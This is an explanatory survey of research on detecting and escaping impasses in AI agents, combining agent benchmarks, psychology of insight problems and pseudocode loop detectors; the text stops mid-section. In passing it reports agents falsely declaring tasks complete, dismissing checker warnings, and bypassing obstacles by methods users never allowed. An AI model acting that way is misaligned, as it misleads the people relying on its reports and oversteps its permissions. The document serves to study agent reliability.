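# Measuring whether AI agents can detect and escape their own impasses

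## What it means for an agent to be stuck

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Agents now take on tasks that last for hours, and during one an agent may reach a point where nothing it does brings it closer to the goal. Some agents then try something else or ask for help. Others repeat one failing action until time runs out, stop and report success, or get past the obstacle by a method the user never allowed. Researchers have begun to measure these differences, partly using ideas from older psychological research on how people get stuck on problems.

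Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a calendar program that shows certain meetings an hour late. The agent runs the program's tests and sees one fail (step 1), opens the file that formats times (step 2), changes a line (step 3) and runs the tests again (step 4). The same test fails, because the cause is a wrong time zone in a settings file, which the agent never opens. The agent spends the next 36 steps editing the time-formatting file in a dozen different ways, testing as it goes, and the run ends at step 40.

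The model only chose the actions. The software around it, the *harness*, ran each command, returned the result and ended the run. The full record of actions and results is the *trajectory*, and the limit of 40 steps is the *step budget*. Budgets vary between studies. *BrowserForge* (2026) gave web agents 30 steps, while *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) allowed 150 actions for each simulated case of helping a patient get care. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead set a time limit of about three hours per robot puzzle.

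*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that the same model completes longer tasks when it runs in a better harness. A harness can also change what being stuck looks like. The one in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) halts a run after three identical actions in a row, three commands it cannot interpret, or 30 steps. An agent in that harness cannot loop on one action for long, even if the model would have kept repeating it without the limit.

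### Impasses, noticed and unnoticed

An *impasse* is a state in which the solver's current approach no longer brings the goal closer, whether or not the solver notices. The calendar agent was at an impasse from its first edit, because no change to the formatting file could have fixed the fault. It had no way of knowing this at step 3, but by the tenth failed edit it had good reason to suspect it.

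Being stuck is separate from noticing it, and researchers have to infer whether the agent noticed from a written remark, a change in behaviour, or a request for help in its trajectory. Agents often get stuck without noticing. In 29% of the runs in *BrowserForge*, the agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same. In another 9%, the agent's written reasoning mentioned an access wall, such as a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep automated visitors out), but the run still failed because the agent had no way past the obstacle it had recognised.

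An agent can also notice an error without noticing that it is stuck. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative trace in which a web agent requests an address and gets an error page. The agent writes that the address may be wrong or the server may be down, then requests the same address a second and third time.

Establishing that an agent is objectively stuck requires knowing what would have worked. Experimenters can know this if they plant the obstacle themselves. Otherwise they need a stand-in based on behaviour. RoboARC counts a failed run as stuck on a step if that step took at least a third of the run and included three or more failed attempts. In a sample of 486 failed runs, 53% met this definition when the agent had only cameras and the robot's own sensors, and 38% when it had full access to the simulator. The rule is easy to apply to a log,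 but it measures effort spent rather than the agent's chance of success. It could classify an agent as stuck even if each attempt came a little closer, and it would always miss an agent that quit after its first failed attempt.

### Four ways out

Impasses differ in what would end them, and the right response differs accordingly.

| What ends the impasse | Everyday example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
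| More attempts with the same approach | A phone line is busy | Wait and redial, up to some limit |
| A new representation | A crossword solver lists blossoms for the clue "flower", when the answer is a river: a thing that flows | Question the reading of the clue |
| Outside help | The office door will not open and the caretaker has the key | Tell the caretaker what the problem is |
| Nothing | The errand is to catch a train that left yesterday | Stop, and explain why |

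The busy line doesn't quite fit the definition, since the approach is sound and only the timing is bad. It belongs in the table because a caller often cannot tell it from the other three cases. One failed attempt does not show whether the next will fail too.

A *representation* is how a solver construes a problem: its elements, the permitted moves and the goal. When the crossword solver rereads "flower", moves become available that more effort under the old reading would not have produced. Psychologists call this shift representational change. Many changes of approach keep the same representation, as when a driver who meets a closed road takes the next one on the same map. The calendar agent needed a new representation, because it had construed the fault as one of formatting and so had no reason to look in the settings file.

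Retrying the same approach can work in one kind of impasse and almost never work in another. *RoboARCade* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, distinguishes precision misses, where the idea is sound but the aim is off, from wrong approaches. With one of the two interfaces tested, the next try after a precision miss succeeded 33% of the time for the model Astra and 37% for Fable. After a wrong approach, the model Sol repeated it on 76% of its retries and recovered 2% of the time. The gap is very wide, though the comparison is loose because the models differ.

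Experiments cover the four kinds unevenly. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) plant faults in coding tasks. Some clear on retry, some need outside help, and one is a bug that is already absent, but none requires a new representation.

An agent can have trouble telling which kind of impasse it is in. In some *BABA-Bench* cases, a clinic does not answer the agent's first call. The line may be busy, the agent may have misunderstood which office handles the request, the clinic may respond only to a doctor's referral, or it may have closed for good. The best next action is often a quick check that would distinguish between these possibilities, such as looking the clinic up again, rather than calling back or giving up.

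The kind of impasse also depends on who is solving the problem. A CAPTCHA that stops an agent takes its user a few seconds to solve. The locked office requires outside help only if the solver accepts that picking the lock is not permitted.

### How failure grows with task length

Getting stuck matters more if it becomes more common as tasks get longer. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON to study how failure grows with task length. They define a task's length as the fewest useful actions a perfect solver would need. The number of actions an agent actually took would be a poor measure, because an agent can take fifty actions while failing at a simple task.

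They then lengthened tasks step by step, either by inserting necessary actions or by joining several tasks into one. The tasks covered web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. The agents ran on two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, and 36.3% of the 3,132 trajectories succeeded. In all four domains, success fell sharply past some length instead of declining evenly. GPT-5-mini's success rate on the robot tasks fell from about 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and then 7%. If the longest tasks had been equivalent to four of the shortest in a row, each with an independent chance of success, the agent should have completed about 74% of them.

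The robot figures, though, show how badly long plans can go wrong when the agent cannot recover, which is not quite the same as getting stuck. The agent wrote a complete plan, which the simulator then executed, so it had no chance to see a block slip and respond.

HORIZON also sorts failures by cause, using a language model as judge. Planning errors were the most common cause for both models, accounting for 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude-4-Sonnet's. "History error accumulation", which includes repeating a failed click, accounted for 0.1% of failures on operating-system tasks and none elsewhere. The low figure probably has more to do with the categories than with the agents' behavior, because a loop usually follows an earlier mistake, and a judge looking for causes will label that mistake.

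Loops also appear in the wider literature. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) brings together 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and groups the recurring failures into six clusters: malformed tool calls, plans that cannot satisfy all their constraints at once, decline over long runs, poor coordination between agents, unsafe actions, and flaws in the benchmarks themselves. Impasses show most clearly in the long runs. In one study it cites, web agents that succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task fell below 10% when the same task was placed inside a longer history, mainly because they lost track of the objective and went into loops. In another, coding agents reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed.

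One mechanism that Albayaydh and colleagues consider is a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent that has accepted a wrong intermediate result has little ability to detect and undo it, so the mistake affects everything that follows. This fits well with an analysis they cite by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR attributes the growth in that length mainly to better reliability and error recovery. However, the paper is a narrative review that takes other papers' numbers as given, and many of those numbers describe models much weaker than newer ones. In RoboARC, GPT-6 Astra solved 86% of the puzzles when it had full access to the simulator. Agents now break down at much longer task lengths, but many failed runs still get stuck on a single step.

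### What a success score leaves out

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks solved, which doesn't show when an agent solved them or how its failed runs ended. With full simulator access, two of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested in RoboARC scored nearly the same, with GPT-6.1 Sol solving 81.1% of the puzzles and Claude Opus 5.5 solving 80.7%. But Sol was still solving puzzles close to the time limit. In each condition, between 11 and 15 of its successes came after minute 160, when Opus had almost stopped adding any. Across all seven agents tested, 40.4% of failed runs used up the time budget, and in another 28.5% the agent gave up because, by its own account, time was running out. On one lock-picking puzzle, Opus gave that reason with about 28 minutes left.

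Knowing which of these endings is typical of an agent helps in improving it. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs that Vasudevan and colleagues recorded, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, and 219 reached the action limit. Gemini 3.7 Flash never reached the limit in an incomplete run, so raising it would probably not help that model. The model Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs, so it might benefit from a higher limit.

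Recording how each run ended helps, but an early stop can mean either that the agent gave up or that it believed it was done. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where coding agents extend their own earlier code stage by stage, only 12% of failed stages ran to within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed stages, the agent reported the stage complete and named no shortcoming.

Runs that exhaust their budget likewise include both stuck agents and agents still making progress. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, does not divide the stronger models' exhausted runs into loops and continued effort, because telling them apart takes a human reader. An automatic rule that looked for three near-identical actions in a row also caught harmless scrolling. In *BrowserForge*, 8% of runs hit the step limit while still making plausible progress. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why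 Enterprise Agents Fail* describes a single model, Kimi-K2, as prone both to quitting when close to a solution and to looping endlessly.

Another HORIZON trace is even harder to classify. An agent looking for the total of a cancelled order reads the correct figure at step 32, decides to report it after visiting another page, and is still browsing without having reported it when the harness ends the run at 60 steps. Under pass/fail scoring, it gets the same score as an agent that never found the order.

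### The abilities to measure

The calendar run could have gone better at several points, each involving a different ability. The agent could have *noticed* that its edits were getting nowhere. It would then have had to *decide whether to continue*, since one more edit is sometimes worth trying. *Changing approach* would have meant looking outside the formatting file. *Recovery* would have required a return to real progress. A new approach alone might not achieve that, because it could also fail, and the dozen abandoned edits would still be in the file, where they could break something else. *Learning* would show only later, if the agent checked the settings sooner on a similar task. If the settings file had been off limits, the agent would have needed to *stop safely*, which means avoiding forbidden workarounds and reporting honestly what was still broken.

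An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. The web agent that kept requesting a dead address had noticed the error but didn't change its approach. In *Multi-step SWE*, a type checker (a tool that finds mismatched kinds of data in code) flagged 11 methods, but an agent running on Claude Fable 5.1 dismissed the warnings, judging the methods acceptable. An agent may also be able to follow a route that it couldn't find on its own. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2.

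Agents are hard to compare on abilities such as recovery, which can be measured only in runs that hit an impasse. A strong agent hits fewer impasses, probably on the harder tasks, and its recovery rate could look worse than a weak agent's for that reason alone. A fair comparison needs both agents to face the same obstacle, so experimenters have good reason to plant obstacles instead of waiting for them to turn up.

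## How people reach an impasse and get past it

For about a century, psychologists have studied how people get stuck by giving them problems designed to cause it. They usually use *insight problems*, short puzzles that most adults know enough to solve but on which many get stuck. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, for example, people have to mount a candle on an upright screen using objects that include a book of matches and a box of nails. The solution is to use the box as a shelf. Research on such puzzles has produced rival explanations of why people get stuck and several ways of measuring when it happens. Some of these measures need only a record of the solver's moves, which an AI agent also leaves.

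### Search in a problem space

In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described problem solving as search. A solver starts in one state, can make certain moves, and wants to reach a goal state. The states reachable through those moves make up the *problem space*. Most problem spaces are too large to search completely, so people use rules of thumb, such as choosing the move that seems to bring them closest to the goal.

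A search can fail because the solver picks moves badly or gives up too soon. It can also fail because the space being searched contains no solution, in which case better searching does not help. Craig Kaplan and Simon studied such a case in 1990. Two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62. People can try one arrangement after another without success. No arrangement can work, because each domino covers one black and one white square, but removing two corners of the same colour leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

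The proof that dominoes can't cover the cut chessboard is short once the solver counts colours instead of placing dominoes. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (Nasvytis and Fan, 2026) summarises Kaplan and Simon's account of insight as a shift of this kind, from searching one problem space to searching another. Kaplan and Simon thought that solvers find the new space by noticing what stays the same across their attempts, such as the last two uncovered squares on the chessboard always having the same colour.

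### From a misleading start to new moves

Kaplan and Simon thought the solver's first representation was incomplete. Stellan Ohlsson thought it was more often misleading, so the solver has to remove something from it rather than add to it. *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) used this idea, now known as representational change theory, to predict which puzzles people would find hard.

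According to the theory, a problem reminds the solver of familiar ones, and knowledge about those automatically comes to mind and limits which moves the solver considers. If none of those moves works, the solver runs out of ideas and stops acting, which is what Knoblich and colleagues mean by an impasse. (The definition used for agents is broader because it includes looping, in which the agent keeps acting.) Continued failure can then change how the solver represents the problem, which brings new moves to mind. If one of them leads to the solution, the solver usually finishes quickly.

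The solver's representation of the problem can change in two ways, deliberately or not. In *constraint relaxation*, the solver drops an unnecessary rule about what counts as a solution. For example, someone at a locked door normally assumes that the door must stay undamaged, and so looks for a key. In an emergency it may be better to drop that assumption and look for an axe. In *chunk decomposition*, the solver breaks a familiar pattern into its parts.

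Knoblich and colleagues also predicted that a constraint would be harder to relax when more of the representation depends on it, and that a pattern would be harder to break up when its parts mean nothing on their own. For example, the Roman numeral VII splits easily into V, I and I, but X splits only into two slanted lines.

### A matchstick problem, worked through

To test these predictions, they used matchstick arithmetic. The solver sees a false equation in Roman numerals, built from matchsticks, and has to make it true by moving exactly one stick, without discarding any. One of the hardest problems is:

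III = III + III

Arithmetic problems are usually about numbers, so people tend to begin by moving a stick between numerals. Moving one from the right-hand side to the left makes the left side four and the right side five. Moving one the other way makes them two and seven, and moving one between the two right-hand numerals leaves them at three and six. These are the only possible changes to the numbers, even if four upright sticks are allowed to stand for four.

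A solver who realises that the signs can change too might take the upright stick from the plus sign, which leaves a minus, and add it to one of the numerals. This gives 4 = 3 − 3, 3 = 4 − 3 or 3 = 3 − 4, all of them false. The solution is to turn the upright stick on its side, so that the plus sign becomes a second equals sign:

III = III = III

To find the solution, the solver has to give up the assumptions that operators are fixed and that an equation contains a calculation. Knoblich and colleagues expected the second to be the hardest to give up, because it concerns the form of the whole equation.

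In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Hamburg worked through two blocks of six problems, with five minutes for each. The second block used new equations that needed the same kinds of change. The table gives an example of each kind of change and the median times, with unsolved problems counted as 300 seconds.

| False equation | Solution | What the solver must change | Median time, first block | Median time, second block |
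|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | A number | 40 s | 33 s |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A number and an operator | 155 s | 38 s |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | An operator and the form of the equation | 300 s | 10 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | A number, by breaking up the X | 140 s | 42 s |

The times in the first block followed the predicted order. Comparing the top and bottom rows is especially useful because both solutions change only a number. The X problem took more than three times as long, which fits the idea that people find it hard to see an X as two separate sticks.

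By the second block, the differences between the kinds of problem had largely disappeared, as expected if a changed representation lasts. But the experimenters told the answer to any student who ran out of time, as more than half did on the hardest problem. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from students being shown the trick rather than finding it themselves.

Nasvytis and Fan gave 189 people five matchstick problems each, with four minutes per problem, and never showed them the answer to a problem they missed. When all five problems needed the same kind of change, estimated accuracy rose from 32% on the first problem to 75% on the fifth. When each problem needed a different kind, accuracy stayed between 32% and 39%. People can evidently reuse a kind of change they found for themselves. Theories of impasse-driven learning start from the same idea.

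### Finding the impasse in the record

Solution times show that some puzzles are harder than others, but not that anyone was stuck. Jones (2003), in *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight*, objected that earlier experiments could not establish when an impasse began or how long it lasted. People solving matchstick arithmetic search in their heads, which researchers could not observe, and researchers had not recorded the timing of moves in puzzles where the moves were visible.

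Eye tracking gives a partial view of that hidden search. In 2001, some of the researchers behind the matchstick experiments recorded the eye movements of 24 students on three problems and divided each attempt into thirds. They reasoned that a person at an impasse would stare, so each fixation (a pause of the eye on one spot) would last longer. Fixations did lengthen over time on the hard problems, but the trend did not differ significantly from the one on the easy problem. Tiredness could also make people stare.

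Where people looked was more informative. Graf, Danek and colleagues (2023) report in *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* that, on the problem that required changing the plus sign, everyone looked mostly at the numbers at first. In the final third, only the eventual solvers turned to the operators.

However, averages of this kind can hide differences between individuals, a criticism Fedor, Szathmáry and Öllinger (2015) made in *Problem solving stages in the five square problem*. If ten people each change their approach abruptly, one in each tenth of the session, the group average rises steadily, although nobody changed gradually.

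Jones therefore looked for impasses person by person. He had 39 psychology students play a computer game in which they slid cars out of the way so that a taxi could leave a car park. In the critical puzzle, the taxi had to move before its exit was clear, and players were reluctant to move it. Jones counted an impasse whenever a player's looking time before a move was at least two standard deviations above that player's own average. All 30 solvers with usable eye data reached an impasse before they first moved the taxi, but only five reached one immediately before that move.

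Comparing players with their own averages accounts for some being slower than others. But almost any long game with uneven timing will contain a move that counts as an impasse, and all seven non-solvers with usable data had one too. A player who was stuck throughout might have none, because every move would be slow.

Even the critical move was an unreliable sign of insight. Of the eight players who needed a hint, five had already moved the taxi and then put it back. During the last impasse before moving the taxi, solvers directed 24% of their fixations at the right-hand side of the car park, where the move would help to free another car, compared with 9% for non-solvers.

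### Sudden and gradual changes

Even with data on individuals, the choice of statistical method can make a sudden change look gradual. Graf and colleagues gave 61 people a matchstick problem that required turning a plus sign into an equals sign, and 34% solved it within five minutes. They divided each attempt into ten equal parts and measured how long people looked at the plus sign in each. Solvers looked at it much more just before they answered. A standard analysis of variance, which fitted a straight line to the ten parts, made this jump look like a steady rise.

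Change-point analysis instead estimates when a trend breaks, and it placed the solvers' shift near the last tenth of the attempt. Graf and colleagues chose this data set because its sudden jump illustrates how the methods differ, so it does not show that sudden shifts are typical. Bilalić et al. (2019), in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*, found that people's attention to the crucial elements often grew gradually before they solved the problem. The earlier it grew, the less sudden the solution felt.

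People can look in the right place and still not solve the problem. After five minutes, Graf and colleagues told the remaining participants that they could change the operators too. Participants immediately shifted their attention to the operators, but only another 11% found the solution. *Insight and search in Katona's five-square problem*, by Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich, describes an experiment in which 168 people were tested using separate hints about where to search and how to see the problem. Neither kind of hint had much effect on its own.

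### Moves in the five-square problem

Eye tracking can't be used on an AI agent, but the agent's moves can be logged. Fedor and colleagues used a log of people's moves to look for impasses in the five-square problem. People see a cross made of five matchstick squares and have to move exactly three sticks to leave four squares of equal size. Most assume that the shape must stay in one piece, so they place sticks only where they touch the original cross. The solution requires placing sticks further out.

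Participants, mostly paid volunteers, had up to 15 minutes to solve the puzzle online. Of the 129 participants, Fedor and colleagues excluded 28 who had made only one attempt. Most of these had solved the puzzle so fast that they might have known it already. For each of the other 101, the researchers tracked how many different grid positions the person had used. They classed three or more moves in a row as search if each involved a new position, and as repetition if none did. They classed a pause as inactivity if it was unusually long for that person. Periods of repetition and inactivity together made up the impasse.

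Stage theories of insight describe a period of search, then an impasse, then a new search that ends in the solution, though some people solve the problem without getting stuck. Only 19 of the 39 solvers and 8 of the 62 non-solvers fit these patterns. Nearly all the rest went back and forth between search and impasse, some many times. A test designed around a single impasse per attempt would misdescribe most of these people.

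The rule is also sometimes wrong, since a new arrangement can reuse old positions. Four solvers reached the solution during a period that met its criteria for an impasse.

Self-reports matched this record poorly. Of the 101 people, 67 had a button to press when they felt stuck. In this group, 79% of non-solvers pressed it at least once, compared with 33% of solvers. But the 42 people who used the button did not press it significantly more often during impasses than during search. They may not have noticed that they were repeating themselves, or may have been too busy to press it. The mismatch could also come from the rule for identifying impasses. Other researchers use feeling-of-warmth ratings, in which people judge how close they are to a solution.

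Speech records more of people's reasoning than a button press does. Nasvytis and Fan asked participants to think aloud, and used a language model to sort their remarks by their role in the reasoning. People considered about two fewer candidate moves on the first problem they solved than on the problems they had failed before it. When the same trick kept recurring, they also began to name the kind of problem, but such remarks rose only from 0.3% to 2.1% of what they said. Most successful solvers would therefore say little to show that they had recognised the pattern. A first success also does not reliably show that someone has changed how they represent the problem, because some of the problems needed no unusual assumption.

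### Progress as the trigger

James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed a rival explanation, progress monitoring theory, in 2001. According to this theory, people choose the move that seems to bring them closest to the goal, and they check whether they are making enough progress to reach it in the moves they have left. When no available move makes enough progress, they start looking for different kinds of moves.

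The main example was the nine-dot problem, in which the solver has to cross out a three-by-three square of dots with four connected straight lines. Each line has to cover a little over two dots on average. The first can easily cover three, and the next two can cover two each. That leaves two dots for the last line, and the solver discovers only then that it cannot reach both. People who can plan several lines ahead discover this sooner.

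In one experiment, MacGregor and colleagues drew the first line for people, either a horizontal line that ran beyond the square or a diagonal that stayed inside it. People did better with the diagonal. The horizontal line should have helped more if the main difficulty were an assumption that lines must stay inside the square, because it breaks that assumption. Jones explains that after the diagonal, the next two lines can cover at most three more dots without leaving the square, compared with four after the horizontal line, so people with the diagonal fall behind earlier.

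Jones used his car-park game to compare progress monitoring theory with representational change theory. One group of 13 players had increasingly hard practice puzzles before the critical one. A second group had the same practice but saw the critical puzzle rotated by 90 degrees, and a third had only easy practice puzzles. The cars' relative positions were the same in every version, so progress monitoring theory gave no reason to expect a difference. If people were stuck because of how they saw the puzzle, the rotation and the easy practice should both have helped. Seven of the 13 players in the first group solved it without a hint, compared with 12 of 13 in each of the others. Jones found some support for both theories but thought representational change explained performance better. The groups were small, however.

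Ormerod and MacGregor (2020) responded with their own matchstick problems in *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*. In one experiment, 133 people each attempted one problem. When the solution required a second equals sign, 12% succeeded if the numbers were small, and 62% succeeded if one large numeral clearly accounted for most of the difference between the two sides. When the equation already contained the second equals sign, the size of the numbers made little difference, with success rates of 72% and 77%.

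Ormerod and MacGregor argue that people found the right stick by looking for a move that would make a big difference, without first having to relax a constraint. They accept that prior knowledge makes the problems hard to begin with. Their experiment seriously challenges the idea that people must let go of an assumption to find the solution, but each success rate comes from only one puzzle, and the puzzles differed in more than the size of their numbers.

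Under the representational change theory, a researcher needs to know which elements of the problem a solver has considered. The progress theory also requires knowing how well the solver seems to be doing, because apparent progress can keep someone on an approach that cannot work. For example, in III = III + III, moving a stick to the left-hand side brings the totals within one of each other but does not help solve the problem.

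### Insight without an impasse

People sometimes have an insight before they have had time to get stuck. Friedlander and Fine (2018) review several examples in *The Penny Drops*. In one study, skilled anagram solvers reported that 47% of their solutions came immediately, 27% came suddenly after fruitless attempts, and 26% came through step-by-step search. In a study of word-association puzzles, people attributed 218 solutions to insight, and 171 of those were almost immediate, taking 7.1 seconds on average.

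One reply is that a very fast answer may seem sudden without involving the full experience of insight. Brain scans have shown different patterns of activity for immediate and delayed insights, and some researchers now leave the immediate ones out of their analyses. Excluding them may well make the phenomenon under study more uniform, but it cannot show that insight requires an impasse.

The five-square study raises the same difficulty. Three solvers reported an "Aha!" moment although their moves showed no repetition or long pause. Six people who never solved the puzzle also reported one. A reported "Aha!" is therefore poor evidence that someone was stuck or that they found the answer.

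A researcher also cannot infer an impasse from the type of puzzle. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016), in *Intuition and Insight*, note that attempts to define insight problems tend to refer back to the feeling of insight, which makes the definition circular. Friedlander and Fine point out that the same puzzle can require insight from one person and only routine work from another, depending on what they already know.

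### When a familiar method works too well

People may keep using a familiar method that works, even when a better one is available, because they lack the reason to switch that repeated failure would give them. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, after a German word for a mental set.

In the 1940s, Abraham Luchins used problems about measuring water to show that people often stick with a method they have learned, even when a simpler one is available or the learned one fails. In a typical training problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the solver has to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the smallest twice. After several such problems, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The old method works, but 23 − 3 is much simpler. Most people who had done the training problems used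 the old method, while people who hadn't usually found the simpler one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the old method fails, and many trained people could not find 28 − 3.

In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had spotted the familiar win said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the one they already knew. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar win no longer worked, strong players could find the shorter one, so lack of skill evidently wasn't why they had missed it. Their reports of searching for alternatives were a poor guide to what they were considering.

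### What a test for any solver needs

Ormerod and Ross argue that research on insight has focused too much on feelings and outcomes and too little on how people generate solutions. Tests of agents could easily repeat this mistake if they only count solved tasks and ask the agent whether it was stuck.

To study the process, the researcher has to know in advance what the solver is likely to overlook. A long look at the plus sign was informative because the theory had already predicted that solvers would neglect it. For the agent repairing the calendar program, the equivalent would be opening the settings file. One such action is not enough evidence, because some of Jones's players moved the taxi without seeing how it helped. The researcher also needs to give the solver a comparison problem that requires the same skills but no new representation. Someone who also fails a comparison problem such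 as VI = VII + I may simply be bad at Roman numerals.

The answer must also be unfamiliar. People can look up classic puzzles online, and the puzzles may be in a language model's training data. Nasvytis and Fan wrote 25 new equations, but a new equation that is solved with a well-known trick might still be too familiar for a model. To detect the Einstellung effect, the researcher also has to know whether a better solution exists, because a solver who uses the old method still gets the right answer.

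Researchers should define an impasse before they see the results, and allow for several in one run or none. They will need to adapt the definition to agents. Long pauses are a doubtful sign of an impasse, because the time an agent takes over a step depends partly on how much text the model writes and how fast its hardware runs. Repeated actions are a more promising sign, if the definition can distinguish a repeated attempt from a new one that uses the same parts.

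Finally, solving one problem does not show that a solver's new representation will last. To test this, the solver should face a second problem that looks different but needs the same change in representation, without being told the answer in between.

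## Detecting a stuck agent from its actions

The harness already logs every action an agent takes, so the easiest way to detect an impasse is to search that log for signs of one, most obviously repetition. Detectors range from a few lines of code that compare each action with the one before it to language models that read whole trajectories. The simple detectors miss many impasses, and although the elaborate ones catch more, it is harder to say exactly what they detect.

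### Identical calls in a row

An agent acts through *tool calls*. Each call names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the file to open or the command to run. The simplest detector takes these calls in order and raises an alarm when the same one comes up *k* times in a row:

```
streak = 0
for each call:
    if it has the same tool and arguments as the previous call:
        streak = streak + 1
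    else:
        streak = 1
    if streak = k:
        raise an alarm
```

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set *k* to three in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. AI safety institutes and other public bodies ran the exercise together. In part of it, two openly released models, identified only as Model E and Model F, attempted hacking puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. The rule flagged 28.9% of Model E's runs and 12.4% of Model F's.

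Seah and colleagues take a match to mean that the agent is stuck in a loop and unable to learn from feedback, but that conclusion is sometimes too strong. In their example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which could have taken it through three different rooms if it was exploring a maze.

A higher threshold reduces such errors but delays detection. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the harness adds a reminder to the model's input after five identical calls in a row. The reminder tells the agent either to move on or, if the calls keep failing, to try a different command. The harness ends the run after eight identical failing calls in a row. The calls must match exactly, so reading the next part of a long file restarts the count. A refusal by the permission system does not count as a failure. All 176 settings in the study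 used the same detector, so the results do not show whether the reminders helped.

### Repeats within a window

An agent that alternates between two useless calls never triggers the streak rule, because no call directly follows itself. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes a coding agent called OpenDev, whose harness looks back over the last 20 calls instead. It converts each call into a *fingerprint*, a short code computed from the tool name and arguments. Identical calls always have the same fingerprint, and different calls almost never do. The rule, with a window of *w* = 20 calls and a limit of *k* = 3, is:

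```
recent = empty list
for each call:
    add the call's fingerprint to recent
    if recent holds more than w fingerprints:
        drop the oldest
    if any fingerprint occurs k times in recent:
        raise an alarm
```

If an agent opens files A, B, A, B and A in that order, the longest streak of identical calls is one, but the window rule raises an alarm at the fifth call. OpenDev then skips the call and adds a warning to the model's input. If the agent makes the same call again, OpenDev pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Bui added the detector after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a nonexistent file. The existing safeguards, which capped the number of steps and counted consecutive reads, took much longer to react and could not distinguish identical calls from different uses of the same tool.

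However, some calls are worth repeating because something has changed in between. The agent repairing the calendar program runs the same test command after each edit, so the third test would raise an alarm as early as step 6. That agent is stuck, but an agent whose second edit was correct would trigger the same alarm, and the harness would skip the test that would have confirmed the fix.

A rule can also look for repeated sequences. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) counts a loop when a sequence of three or more actions occurs at least twice in a trial. Success rates were lower when a larger share of trials had loops (correlation −0.69). This doesn't show that the loops caused the failures, because failed runs tend to be longer and so have more chances to repeat a sequence by accident. In the joint testing exercise, for example, failed baseline runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones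 averaged 28.

### The same attempt in different words

Agents often retry an idea with a slightly different command. *Module loop_detect*, the documentation for a detector in a software library, describes a rule that ignores superficial differences between commands, such as quotation marks and optional flags. The detector also compares outputs and responds when different commands keep producing the same result. The output comparison would still miss the calendar agent if it counts only consecutive matches, because the output of an edit comes between any two test results.

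Another option is to compare consecutive steps in the agent's written reasoning. Seah and colleagues did this using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct items (such as words) that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. "Click cell A4 again" and "click cell A5 again" share three of five distinct words, so their similarity is 60%. They counted reasoning as stagnant when the similarity was above 75%. By this measure, 55.3% of Model E's runs contained stagnant reasoning, compared with 3.6% of Model F's.

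Word overlap is a crude measure of whether an idea has changed. Suppose the calendar agent first writes "the fault is in the formatting file, not the settings file" and then writes the same sentence with the two files swapped. The word overlap is 100%, although the agent has made the change of representation it needed. The opposite error occurs when an agent restates a failed plan in entirely new words.

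*TIDE* (2026) checks whether the environment has returned to an earlier state, regardless of wording. A *cycle* is a series of actions that ends in the state where it began, or a single action that changes nothing. If the agent immediately repeats the same cycle, the repeat is a *loop*. The *loop ratio* is the share of all actions that belong to loops. If an agent walks into the same wall four times and does nothing else, the first attempt is a cycle and the other three are loops, so the loop ratio is 75%.

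On a task of crossing a grid without falling into holes, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a loop ratio of 32.0%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct 63.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never exceeded 0.2% in any of the five environments in the main experiment. In a simulated web shop, these two models had loop ratios of zero but still failed more than half the tasks, solving 41.0% and 43.2% respectively.

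State comparison suits grids and puzzles, which can return to exactly the same state. For tasks on a screen, *TIDE* has to count two images as the same state if they are similar enough. In a coding task, almost every edit produces a new state, even if all the edits are useless.

### Falling variety

A detector can also measure how varied an agent's recent actions are, without looking for a particular repeat. The usual measure is *entropy*. If *pᵢ* is the share of recent actions that are of type *i*, then

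H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

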